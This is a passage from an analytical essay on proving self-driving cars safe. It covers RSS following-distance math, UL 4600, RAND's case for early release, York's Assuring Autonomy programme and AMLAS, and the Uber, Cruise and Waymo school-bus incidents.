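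PEGASUS only partly solved the problem of proving a self-driving car safe before release. Steininger wrote that nobody could provide valid statistical proof of the expected safety before the system went on sale, and that makers would have to monitor and improve their cars afterwards. The method gives an approval authority much better reasons for approving a car than a mileage total does, but some of the proof has to come from the public using the cars.

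The funders wanted rapid introduction, but the research still covered hazards where a bad result would have counted against the product. On motorways around Cologne and Bonn, BASt studied how traffic density affects drivers who have to take back control, and on a test track it studied how they handle an unexpected event soon afterwards. Acceptance nevertheless shaped the whole structure of the safety argument. Steininger set it out in layers, with wide public acceptance as the motivation and, beneath it, goals that the cars must meet "in order to achieve acceptance". A hazard that the public neither sees nor minds has no obvious place in such a scheme, unless a law or standard already covers it.

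### A following distance with a proof

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance systems, warned in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* of a "winter of autonomous driving" if the industry could not guarantee safety at a price that allowed mass production. They guessed that society would accept machine drivers only if they were a thousand times safer than people, with one death per billion hours of driving. Testing whether a car met that standard would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and every change to the driving software would restart the count.

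They also distrusted scenario tests, because a car that passes every listed scenario may fail in a similar unlisted one, particularly if its makers tuned it to the list. A simulator that was accurate for one version of the software might also be inaccurate for the next, because the new version might do something odd that confuses human drivers, and the simulator might not reproduce their confusion.

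Their alternative, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), defines careful driving mathematically and proves that a car that follows the definition will not cause a crash. It formalises five rules: don't hit the car in front, don't cut in recklessly, don't take right of way when others fail to give it, be careful where visibility is poor, and avoid a crash if you can without causing another.

The first rule requires a minimum distance behind the car in front:

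d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)² / 2b − v_f² / 2B

Here vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. In the worst case, the rear car accelerates at rate a until it responds and then brakes at only rate b, while the front car brakes at rate B. If the sum is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues left the values to regulators, so the ones here are illustrative. Both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) when the front car brakes at B = 8 metres per second squared. The rear car accelerates at a = 3 metres per second squared during its response time of ρ = 0.5 seconds, then brakes at b = 5 metres per second squared. It covers 15.4 metres and reaches 31.5 metres per second before braking, then needs another 99.2 metres to stop. The front car stops in 56.3 metres, so the gap has to be 15.4 + 99.2 − 56.3,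 or about 58 metres.

| Assumption changed | Minimum distance |
|---|---|
| None | 58 m |
| The front car never brakes harder than 6 | 40 m |
| The front car could stop instantly | 115 m |
| The rear car takes 1.5 seconds to respond | 111 m |

If the gap falls below the minimum, the car must brake at b or harder once the response time has passed, and it may not set off from a standstill until the gap is safe again. The proof starts from a moment when the gap is safe and shows that, each time the gap becomes too short, the required braking either restores a safe gap or stops the car before it hits anything.

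The guarantee holds only if its assumptions do. With B set at 6, cars can drive close together and traffic flows, but a front car that brakes at 8 may get hit. With B set very high, the car keeps enough distance to cope with anything ahead stopping almost instantly, which holds up the motorway. Choosing B means deciding how much danger to accept in return for smoother traffic, and that can't be settled by mathematical proof. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accepted this and asked for early talks with regulators. They also said that adopting a safety model early would let the industry concentrate on "a path that will lead to acceptance".

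RSS also covers only crashes that the car causes through its driving decisions. Another driver can still hit the car, and the car can still fail to detect a pedestrian. The Mobileye team addressed sensing errors by using separate sensor systems that each detect the same objects, and estimated that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would then be enough for validation. This approach reduces the amount of driving needed by much less if the same bad weather blinds all the sensors.

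The RSS model gave mathematicians well-defined problems. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) proves that the RSS distances are optimal and adds a method for testing driving software against them. It also lists earlier studies of how RSS behaves on German motorways and on slopes.

### UL 4600

Scenario results and theorems each support part of a claim that a car is safe, but they still have to be combined into a single argument. In April 2020 the American standards body UL published UL 4600, which requires the developer to make that argument in a safety case.

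A developer claiming that its car will stop for a child who steps out from behind a parked bus might support the claim with separate tests of the sensors and of the brakes on a wet road. UL 4600 lists many hazards and common mistakes that the developer has to address or justify leaving out, and an independent assessor checks the developer's argument, or safety case. The standard also requires the developer to keep measuring after release whether the claims hold. If cars in service keep detecting children later than the safety case assumed, the developer has to revise it.

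The standard doesn't prescribe particular tests or set an acceptable level of risk. This makes it flexible enough for a technology that changes every few months, and leaves the hardest judgement to the developer or a regulator.

No regulator in the United States was in a position to judge whether a self-driving car was safe enough to release. Blumenthal and Fraade-Blanar (2020) pointed out that the federal vehicle safety standards did not address automated driving systems. Late in 2020, the Department of Transportation proposed a framework based on the industry's own standards. Three years later, Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University and the primary author of UL 4600, was still asking Congress to require UL 4600 and several related standards. Until a government required UL 4600, companies that disliked its requirements could ignore it. In *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip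 Koopman* (2023), he said that companies had "a huge incentive to cut corners on safety" to reach their next round of funding.

### Fear as a roadblock

While engineers tried to prove that self-driving cars were safe, psychologists studied whether the public would trust them. In *Psychological roadblocks to the adoption of self-driving vehicles* (2017), Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan described three obstacles. People approve of cars that would sacrifice a passenger to save several pedestrians, but would rather own one that protects its passengers. They are also likely to overreact to crashes, which news coverage makes vivid, and they can't see how the car makes its decisions. The researchers suggested remedies that included preparing the public for inevitable accidents and finding out what information people need to trust the cars.

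The paper treated psychological research as an aid to adoption. It identified a real problem, since a scare could keep a life-saving car off the road for years. But people may have a reason to react strongly to a single crash. A fault in one self-driving car probably exists in every car with the same software, whereas one drunk driver reveals little about other drivers. A researcher would have to know how safe the cars were to call the reaction excessive, and nobody knew that in 2017.

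Philosophers disagreed about how much attention the dilemmas deserved. Himmelreich (2018), in *Never Mind the Trolley*, argued that cases where a car must choose whom to kill clarify only a narrow range of issues, and turned to the ethics of everyday driving. Bhargava and Berkey (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving*, argued that under certain plausible conditions driving yourself would become as wrong as driving drunk, and a ban on new human-driven cars would be justified.

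### The case against waiting

Nidhi Kalra, who had helped to show that test driving could not prove self-driving cars safe, also made the best-known argument for releasing them early. In RAND's *The Enemy of Good* (2017), she and David Groves compared a policy that allows the cars on the road when they are 10% safer than the average human driver with policies that wait until they are 75% or 90% safer. They modeled 500 possible futures and found none in which waiting saved more lives in the long run. In some, waiting led to more than half a million additional deaths.

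RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two scenarios. In the first, cars that are 10% safer than human drivers go on sale in 2020. They account for 80% of miles driven after 40 years, become about 90% safer by 2035, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the second, regulators hold the cars back until they are nearly perfect in 2040. The cars then reach the same share of miles in 30 years, but save only 580,000 lives by 2070.

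The argument deserves serious attention. More than 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016, and a regulator who looks only at crashes involving self-driving cars will miss any deaths that an earlier release would have prevented.

The main weakness of admitting self-driving cars once they are 10% safer is that someone has to know when they have reached that level. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, showing a 10% reduction in deaths would take about 51 billion miles of test driving, or more than 2,000 years for the fleet of 100 cars they assumed. Kalra said in 2017 that there was no accepted method for telling when a car had reached a given level of safety. In practice, a regulator can only admit cars it believes are 10% safer, and it will sometimes be wrong.

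The harm from releasing unsafe cars in the early years is easy to estimate. If self-driving cars drive 5% of American miles, they replace human drivers who would have caused about 1,850 of the country's 37,000 annual road deaths. Cars that are 10% safer than human drivers would prevent 185 deaths a year, while cars that are 30% more dangerous would add 555. If those are the only two possibilities, release reduces expected deaths that year only if the chance that the cars are safer is above 75%.

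The very large savings in lives come decades later, after the cars have improved and spread, so most of the dispute is about whether a delay holds back improvement as well as sales. In a hypothetical case, the cars would save 1,000 lives in their first year, 2,000 in the second and so on for 50 years. If a one-year delay shifts the whole schedule, 50,000 fewer lives are saved by the end of the period. If engineers keep improving the cars during the delay, and sales are back on the original schedule by the sixth year, at most 15,000 fewer are saved.

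Kalra and Groves assumed that cars learn mainly by driving, and that wide use would speed this up. This is partly right, since rare events turn up more often in a large fleet. But a company can also learn from simulation, recordings of human driving and a test fleet with safety drivers, all of which can continue while a release is delayed. RAND says the underlying model calculates what follows from the user's guesses and doesn't predict how fast the cars will improve or spread. Agreement across 500 futures is therefore weaker evidence than it sounds. Every policy compared also allows only cars that are already safer than people, so nearly every early mile saves lives by assumption.

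Comparing early release with waiting for nearly perfect cars also makes early release too easy to defend. Few critics wanted to wait 20 years, and a comparison with a two-year delay for independent safety assessment would have been closer to the choices that regulators faced. Kalra thought the right answer probably lay "somewhere in between", because a backlash after an early crash could halt the industry and lead to the most deaths of all. That concession counts against early release even by the enabler argument's own standard.

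RAND paid for the work from donations and its own income, and disclosed that Kalra's husband was president of Nuro, a self-driving vehicle start-up. It stated that neither he nor his employers had influenced the work. Either way, whether the figures are valid depends on their assumptions, which anyone can change in the online version of the model.

Other critics object to the choice of comparison. In *Selling AI*, Bailey and Erickson (2019) complained that promoters who cite 1.25 million road deaths a year worldwide neglect other ways to prevent them, and assume that the cars would work on roads in countries such as India. Koopman told Congress that automatic emergency braking, better road design, more seat-belt use and public transport would save lives more cheaply, and warned against a "manufactured urgency". A country can pursue these measures alongside self-driving cars, so they don't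 refute Kalra and Groves. But they weaken the claim that anyone who delays a self-driving car is choosing road deaths, and by making human driving safer, they reduce the number of lives lost to each year of delay. In January 2026, Zipper (2026) was still disputing the suggestion that regulations which hinder robotaxis are "effectively killing people".

A total of lives saved also does not show who is saved. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman imagines a country where self-driving cars cut road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but every victim is a child on a marked crossing, hit by a car that ran a red light. He expects the public to reject such cars, and thinks it would be right to. He would still require the cars to be at least as safe as human drivers overall, but would also require them to obey traffic law, avoid crashes a competent driver would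 avoid, and not shift risk onto any group of road users. A developer who accepted those conditions would need to study pedestrians, school zones and fire crews separately, even if the car's average safety was already good enough to sell it.

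## A British research programme built from a list of barriers, 2016–2026

Carmakers and their governments looked for proof of safety one product at a time. In January 2018 engineers at the University of York began a wider search, covering robots in hospitals, ships, factories and mines as well as cars. They published a list of the barriers to adoption they wanted to remove, so anyone can compare it with the problems they went on to study.

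### What the Foundation's panel asked for

The search grew out of the Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Foresight review of robotics and autonomous systems* (2016). The Foundation is a charity that funds engineering research and owns Lloyd's Register, a company that sells independent safety assurance to shipping, energy and transport firms.

The Foundation's expert panel began with how robots could improve safety. In the North Sea oil industry, remotely operated vehicles had largely replaced divers by the 1990s, which reduced deaths and injuries. The panel thought that further gains like this depended on private investors, who would not invest until the technical and commercial risks fell. It recommended work in nine areas, including cybersecurity, shared data and skills. Most of the recommendations concerned assurance, where the panel saw "white space" that the Foundation's money could fill.

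Like the Defense Science Board, the panel worried about machines that keep learning after they are tested. Engineers can switch the learning off before the test and leave it off, but that makes the machine less useful.

When it announced the programme, the University of York (2017) put the review's point more strongly, writing that the Foundation had identified assurance and regulation as "one of the biggest obstacles" to gaining the benefits of robots. The panel had not used those words. The panel had also written that nobody would be able to guarantee safety fully in some applications, which limits the decisions people can expect a machine to handle.

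### Money and structure

The Assuring Autonomy International Programme had £10 million from the Foundation and about £2 million from the university for an initial five years. John McDermid, a specialist in software safety, led it. Richard Clegg, the Foundation's chief executive, said at the launch that assuring safety would be "key to uptake and application".

*Introduction to the Assuring Autonomy International Programme* (Kelly, 2018) describes four strands of work: support for demonstrator projects, more fundamental research, training, and help for the international community. A demonstrator was a prototype or working system that researchers used as a test case. The first five included construction machines from Volvo in Sweden, a medication management system in a Derby intensive care unit, and road vehicles in Japan. All four strands contributed to a "Body of Knowledge", a free collection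 of guidance and case studies.

The programme ran until 2023. The University of York's *The Assuring Autonomy International Programme* lists 26 demonstrators, 169 peer-reviewed papers and more than 1,000 people trained. Eleven of the demonstrators were in health and social care and four in the car industry, according to the university's *AAIP Demonstrators*.

### Fourteen barriers

The University of York's *Critical Barriers to Assurance and Regulation (C-BARs)* defines a critical barrier as a problem that someone must solve, for a particular system or field, to avoid at least one of five risks:

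- a safe system cannot go into use, and people lose its benefits;
- an unsafe system goes into use, because nobody has clear evidence about how it will operate;
- people adopt safe technology slowly;
- adoption makes little progress in a whole field;
- accidents and incidents lead to a backlash.

Three of these five risks are losses from too little adoption, and one is an unsafe release. The fifth, which York names as public backlash against a technology after accidents, is harder to classify because the accidents injure people before they cause the backlash.

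The number of risks does not show how much weight York gave each, and an engineer could reasonably worry more about one unsafe system than about the other four risks together. But the definition still affects what qualifies for study. A problem can count as a critical barrier merely because it slows adoption. Harm from a machine that works as intended, such as job losses, qualifies only if it holds back adoption in some way.

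York listed 14 barriers, which fall into four rough groups.

| Subject | Barriers | A question York wanted answered |
|---|---|---|
| How the machine behaves | Adaptation; bounding behaviour; cross-domain usage; systems of systems | If a robot avoids people reliably in a factory, how can anyone tell whether it will in a hospital? |
| People working with it | Explanations; handover; human–robot interaction; monitoring | How can an operator who only watches the machine stay attentive? |
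| Evidence before use | Simulation; training and testing AI; validation; verification | Do the training and test data cover enough of the environment? |
| Judging risk and accidents | Risk acceptance; incident and accident investigation | What must a system record so that investigators can explain an accident? |

The wording of the list favours release. The descriptions of all four barriers about evidence refer to what would be enough "to allow controlled use", and none of the 14 descriptions refers to what would be enough to refuse it. But York added a note that regulators approve some systems without any agreed way of assessing them, because the rules give no grounds for rejection. If researchers found a way to assess such a system, a regulator might for the first time have a good reason to reject it.

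### Handover and bounding behaviour

Handover is the moment when a machine returns control to a person, for example when a car drives into fog and its sensors stop working reliably. The Foundation's panel had called it a myth that even skilled operators can take over suddenly and safely. The panel suggested that it might be better for the machine to keep making decisions, or to pause, even though it would sometimes fail.

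SafeSCAD, a demonstrator on shared control in cars, kept the handover from car to driver and tried to make the driver ready for it. The researchers designed a system that tracks the driver's eye movements and heart rate, estimates attentiveness with a neural network, and sounds alerts or changes the car's speed in response. They chose the rules for these actions with probabilistic model checking, a mathematical method for calculating how likely a design is to reach a bad state. In a related study, *DeepTake* (2021), Pakdamanian, Sheng and colleagues used similar measurements to predict how drivers would respond to a request to take over. The predictions were right 96% of the time about whether the driver meant to take over, 93% about how long it would take and 83% about how well the driver would do it.

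Other road users depend most on how well the driver takes over, and predictions of this were wrong about one time in six. Even an imperfect forecast is useful, because a car that predicts a poor takeover can sound an alarm or slow down. But the forecast doesn't settle whether a car that relies on handover should be on sale at all. Researchers would have to compare it with a car that can stop safely without the driver's help.

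Bounding behaviour means finding the limits within which a machine is safe and keeping it inside them. A demonstrator in intensive care addressed this problem using the AI Clinician, software that learned from hospital records to recommend doses of fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) described four kinds of hazardous decision and used past records to compare how often the doctors made them with how often the software would have. The software made fewer hazardous decisions of three kinds, and the difference in the fourth was not statistically significant. The team then retrained the software with penalties for hazardous recommendations, which made it safer with no loss of performance.

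The study provides useful evidence about four known hazards. The team decided in advance what counted as hazardous, so the results could have been unfavourable to the software. But the software treated no patients in the study, and a doctor who seemed to act dangerously may have known something that the records left out.

### AMLAS

York's best-known product is AMLAS, a method for building a safety case for one machine-learning component of a larger system. Richard Hawkins and colleagues published it in 2021. Each of its six stages ends with a written argument and the evidence for it.

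A hypothetical driverless tractor must not run over anyone hidden in the crop. It moves at 3 metres per second, takes one second to respond, then brakes at 2 metres per second squared. It travels 3 metres before braking and 2.25 metres while braking, so it needs 5.25 metres to stop.

1. **Scoping.** Engineers state what the whole tractor must do and which part of that duty falls on the learned component. Here the component is a camera system that must report any person within 10 metres.
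2. **Safety requirements.** They turn the duty into something measurable. The camera takes about 15 pictures while the tractor covers the 4.75 metres between first sight and the last moment to brake. If it misses a person in 20% of pictures and the misses are independent, it will miss all 15 about once in 30 billion approaches. But a child crouching in tall wheat may be invisible in every picture. So the engineers set the limit per approach, at one miss in 1,000, and require it to hold in dust, in low sun and for people who are crouching.
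3. **Data.** They collect pictures that are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, and divide them into sets for training, for the developers' own tests and for final verification. A collection of 70,000 pictures is incomplete if none shows a child in dust.
4. **Model learning.** Developers choose a type of model, train it and record why they made each choice. They use their own test set to check that it handles pictures it did not learn from.
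5. **Verification.** People independent of the developers test the model on pictures the developers have never seen. By the formula that Kalra and Paddock applied to test miles, about 3,000 approaches without a miss would show with 95% confidence that the limit holds, provided the approaches resemble real ones.
6. **Deployment.** Engineers install the component and check that the earlier assumptions still hold. If the tractor's own computer takes 2.5 seconds to respond, the stopping distance grows to 9.75 metres and almost the whole margin is gone. They also plan for errors, for example by stopping the tractor when mud covers the lens.

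When the evidence at one stage is too weak, the engineers return to an earlier stage. The method can therefore hold back a release for as long as the component fails, because the developer cannot complete the safety case without good enough evidence. But AMLAS starts from safety requirements that others have already set for the whole system, so it has no stage for asking whether, for example, a driverless tractor is a good idea on a farm where children play. York later published a companion method, SACE, that covers the whole system and its surroundings.

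### Did any project advise against a system?

The University of York's public list of results includes changes to regulation and policy, better practice, papers and training, but no project that ended in advice against using a system. The Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Centre for Assuring Autonomy (CfAA) publishes Demonstrator Project Review* says the 26 projects helped organisations make decisions that "support the scaling up of safe autonomy". According to the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Assuring autonomy for the benefit of all*, the annual reports for 2018 to 2022 were meant to document progress and "showcase" the work, so advice against using a system was unlikely to appear in them.

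That is weak evidence that no project ever reached a negative conclusion. A team can tell a partner privately that a design isn't acceptable, and the partner can drop it without announcing the decision. Also, a hospital or manufacturer that volunteers a system for study usually hopes to use it. Researchers who find a hazard in such a project have good reason to change the design or narrow the conditions of use, as the AI Clinician team did by retraining its software.

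In other respects the programme looks less like an aid to adoption. Kelly told an audience in 2018 that many of the technical problems had "no known solutions", and a funder who wanted only quick approvals would have chosen easier problems. York also worked with regulators and published its methods openly, so people outside the development team could use them to challenge a developer's claims.

### Ethics, law and the person in charge

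Some of the programme's researchers studied questions that engineering evidence could not answer. In *Mind the Gaps* (2020), Burton, Habli and colleagues described three gaps that open when a machine takes over decisions from people. Designers cannot fully specify what they want the machine to do in a complex world. The people who would normally answer for a decision may no longer control or understand it well enough to be blamed fairly. An injured person may then have nobody to sue successfully. A demonstrator project at Swansea University covered regulation and liability in autonomous shipping.

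*A principles-based ethics assurance argument pattern for AI and autonomous systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2023) extended the safety case into an argument that a system is ethically acceptable. The developer has to show that the system does good, avoids unjustified harm and respects people's autonomy, and that its benefits and risks are shared fairly among everyone affected. A delivery robot could pass every safety test and still fail this argument if it made pavements harder for blind pedestrians to use while only other people benefited. The programme therefore produced a reason to refuse a machine that works as designed, but it has no effect unless the developer accepts the argument.

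Effective human oversight also took more than adding a person to the system. Preston, Sujan and Habli describe the programme as an attempt to bring several disciplines to safety assurance. One of its health projects examined software that Copenhagen had already piloted to detect signs of cardiac arrest in emergency calls. In a randomised trial there, Blomberg and colleagues (2021) found that the software recognised more cardiac arrests than the call handlers did, but handlers who received its alerts did not recognise significantly more than those who didn't. A test of the software alone would not have shown this. The finding helps adoption if it leads to better alerts, but until then it is a good reason for an ambulance service not to buy the software.

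### The successor centre and the 2026 review

In 2024 York and the Foundation launched a £10 million successor, the Centre for Assuring Autonomy. Its purpose, according to the University of York's *Centre for Assuring Autonomy*, is to tackle safety challenges that prevent society from "unlocking the full benefits" of AI and autonomy. At the Centre's launch for the shipping industry, organisers asked the audience what held autonomous ships back. The Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Confidence in autonomous systems key to wide-scale adoption in the maritime industry* lists the main answers as safety assurance, the business case and regulation. McDermid, now the Centre's director, concluded that assurance was closely linked to the business case. The audience included insurers, lawyers, regulators and technology firms, and a survey of dockworkers or coastal towns might have produced a different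 list.

Two years later the Foundation published a literature review it had commissioned from Careful Industries, a British research studio, to prepare for a new Foresight Review on the safe adoption of AI in engineered systems. In *The AI Safety Paradox*, Coldicutt, Anyamele and colleagues (2026) analysed 333 sources on critical infrastructure, workers and the environment. The Foundation's panel had worried in 2016 that investors would hold back until someone could assure the machines, but Coldicutt and colleagues found that pressure to deploy untested technology quickly can displace assurance altogether.

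Their paradox is that AI often brings measurable safety gains along with new harms, and the people harmed may not be those who benefit. For example, cameras that detect danger can protect workers on a hazardous site, while the people who labelled the training images work elsewhere for low pay in poor conditions. York's 14 barriers do not cover such workers, or the water and energy that data centres use, and an excellent safety case for the cameras could omit both.

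The review is a broad survey based on a literature search limited to 20 days, which included news reports and social media posts alongside academic papers. Some of its evidence is only suggestive, such as the correlations between workers' exposure to robots and depression in China, the United States and Germany. The Foundation asked how to adopt AI safely, which assumes that adoption will happen, but Coldicutt and colleagues used that question to argue for studying the whole supply chain and monitoring systems long after they enter service. Some effects, such as harm to workers' mental health or the extra miles people travel once cars drive themselves, may take years to appear, and no test before release would detect them.

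## What self-driving cars in service showed had gone unstudied, 2018–2026

Some failures appear only in daily use, and self-driving cars have now been on public roads long enough to produce several. Three cases led to federal investigations in the United States: a death in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, a pedestrian dragged along a San Francisco street in 2023, and a series of robotaxis (driverless taxis) that passed stopped school buses in 2025 and 2026. In each case, engineers already knew about the main hazard but knew less about how software, staff and regulators would handle it together.

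### Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Volvo that Uber was testing hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, away from any crossing. An Uber employee sat at the wheel to take over if the automated system failed, but was looking at a phone.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes but can't penalise anyone, found that the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was over 100 metres away and had ample room to stop. The software labelled her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the label changed, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it failed to predict that she would cross in front of the car. Uber's engineers had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside crossings. When the software registered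 an imminent collision, with 1.2 seconds left, it held back the brakes for a second, a delay the engineers had added to prevent needless emergency stops. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking.

In November 2019 the NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the Uber crash. It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its operators and failure to guard against complacency, the inattention that sets in when a machine nearly always works. It faulted Arizona for overseeing the tests too loosely.

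Psychologists had studied this kind of inattention for 70 years. In 1948 Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a moving pointer for occasional double jumps, and found that they missed more of the jumps after the first half hour. Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why someone who only monitors a machine makes a poor backup for it. The risk to pedestrians away from crossings was also known, since about three-quarters of American pedestrian deaths happened away from intersections. Germany's PEGASUS project would not have helped much, because its test case was a car on a motorway. But Uber could have acted on what was already known. It had recently cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, and no regulator required it to show that one was enough.

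### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi braked but ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Its software had classified the collision as a side impact and lost track of her, although a camera still showed her legs. Exponent, an engineering firm that reviewed the crash for Cruise, concluded that an alert human driver would not have moved off without checking.

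Three weeks later the California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits to run driverless cars. It said the cars were an unreasonable risk to the public and that Cruise had misrepresented their safety. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that staff had tried to show regulators the full video, but that a poor internet connection often interrupted it and nobody mentioned the dragging aloud. The firm also criticised Cruise's "us versus them" attitude to regulators. Cruise later admitted giving federal investigators a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024.

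Behaviour after a crash was already a recognised topic. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of car safety, had asked developers in 2017 to plan for it, and Waymo (2017) included a section headed "Data Recording and Post-Crash Behavior" in its safety report. But NHTSA's guidance listed moving the car off the road as one way to make it safe after a crash, and the Cruise car tried to do that. The danger that this standard remedy could injure someone under the car had received much less attention, which makes it a better example of a neglected question than anything in the Tempe case.

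Simulation and track tests could not have predicted the failure to disclose the dragging, because they do not test whether a company will be candid with its regulator. The projects that aimed to prove cars safe mostly assumed honest reporting, even though the Atomic Energy Commission's silence about its failed cooling test had already shown that this assumption was unsafe.

### Stopped school buses, 2025–2026

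American drivers must generally stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop sign. In September 2025, some robotaxis from Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent Alphabet, began stopping for school buses and then driving past them while the signs were still out.

Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars had a feature for getting out of the way of public buses, school buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025 Waymo released software that changed how the cars predict what others on the road will do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus, and drove on to clear the way. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October and updated every car between 5 and 17 November. By then the company knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault, but no car had hit anyone.

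NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, after an incident in Atlanta. In Austin, the school district documented 19 violations, one of them while a student was crossing the street. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while students travelled to and from school, and that Waymo refused. Waymo said its fix had already made the cars better than human drivers around school buses. In December it filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles.

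The violations continued. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin correctly stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) also reports that five cars with human drivers passed the same bus. The recall could not have prevented the Waymo's violation, because it addressed a different cause.

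In November 2026 NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened a recall query into 2,895 vehicles to check whether the remedy was adequate. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo said the remedy was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The post also notes that the public filing conceals the total number of incidents.

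Without the total and the dates, "most" is hard to interpret. The faulty software was in wide use for only about two months, much less than the time since. As a hypothetical example, if there were 20 incidents in those two months and 30 in the next ten, most would have come after the fix even though the monthly rate had fallen by 70%. But Waymo had presented the problem as solved, and it would not be if the rate had fallen by only 70%. NHTSA has not yet decided whether the remedy failed, and the NTSB has not published a probable cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the board's final report to take 12 to 24 months.

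Engineers had worked on recognising school buses well before this, and Google received a patent in 2016 on a way for self-driving cars to do it. The September 2025 fault arose because a feature that had caused no such trouble before combined badly with a new method of prediction. Bornstein had listed this kind of emergent behaviour among the Pentagon's unsolved testing problems a decade earlier. The January incident points to a less familiar question about remote assistance. Studies of handover, including those in PEGASUS and at York, mainly concerned a driver sitting in the car. A robotaxi company relies on someone far away who sees the scene on a screen and has to answer quickly, and a wrong answer can overrule a car that was behaving correctly.

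Waymo was willing to limit its service over other hazards. In 2026 it recalled its software because cars could drive into flooded roads, and again because they could enter closed construction zones on freeways. NHTSA records that Waymo tightened its weather restrictions while it worked on the flooding problem. Waymo also restricted freeway driving while it worked on the construction-zone problem. The Austin school district had asked for the same kind of temporary limit around school hours.

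### Waymo's crash record

Carmakers and their funders had said that safety research would get self-driving cars onto the road and save lives. Waymo's record is the best evidence that they were right. Waymo compares human drivers' crashes with those of its own cars over the 271.3 million miles they drove without anyone at the wheel in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta up to June 2026. It takes its own crashes from reports that NHTSA requires and counts them regardless of fault. It takes human crashes from police records in the same areas, gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, and raises the number of injury crashes to allow for the 32% that people never report.

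Human drivers would have been in roughly 1,020 injury crashes over that distance, and Waymo's cars were in about 180, a reduction of 82%. For crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, the reduction was 95%, from about 58 to 3. The reduction varied with the type of crash.

| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
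| One vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Two vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Secondary crash, after an earlier collision | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Waymo analyses its own cars, but it publishes the data, and its researchers have published the method in a peer-reviewed journal. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. Waymo's cars sometimes travel empty, which leaves fewer people to injure, but crashes in which an airbag opened also fell by 82%. The advantage doesn't seem to come only from driving newer cars, either. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims with the insurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles, in which its cars had 90% fewer injury claims than the newest human-driven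 models.

The benchmark leaves out freeways and snowy cities, and doesn't adjust for the time of day, although crashes are more common late at night. It also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so beating it is easier than beating a sober, attentive driver. Waymo defends this choice by saying that its cars replace the average driver. The comparison is fair for judging whether roads are getting safer, but a regulator may want to hold a machine to a higher standard.

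Waymo calculates that at least 841 people avoided injury, assuming that every mile its cars drove replaced a mile that a person would have driven. Some passengers would otherwise have walked or taken a train. But at the measured rates, injury crashes would increase only if Waymo's cars drove more than five miles for each human-driven mile they replaced.

The comparison provides very little evidence about deaths. At the 2013 American rate that RAND used, about three deaths would be expected over 271.3 million miles of human driving, and chance alone could easily produce one or five. RAND's minimum of 275 million miles applies only if nobody dies, and Waymo's cars have already been in fatal crashes. In January 2025, for example, a speeding driver in San Francisco ran into a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and one person died. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because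 it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result, though the sharp fall in serious injuries is a good reason to expect fewer deaths.

The record also doesn't show that RAND was right to favour releasing cars that are only 10% safer than human drivers, because cars that avoid four-fifths of injury crashes would pass almost any test a cautious regulator might have set. Waymo nonetheless cites RAND's model when it explains why it doesn't wait for perfect technology.

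### Who bears the risk

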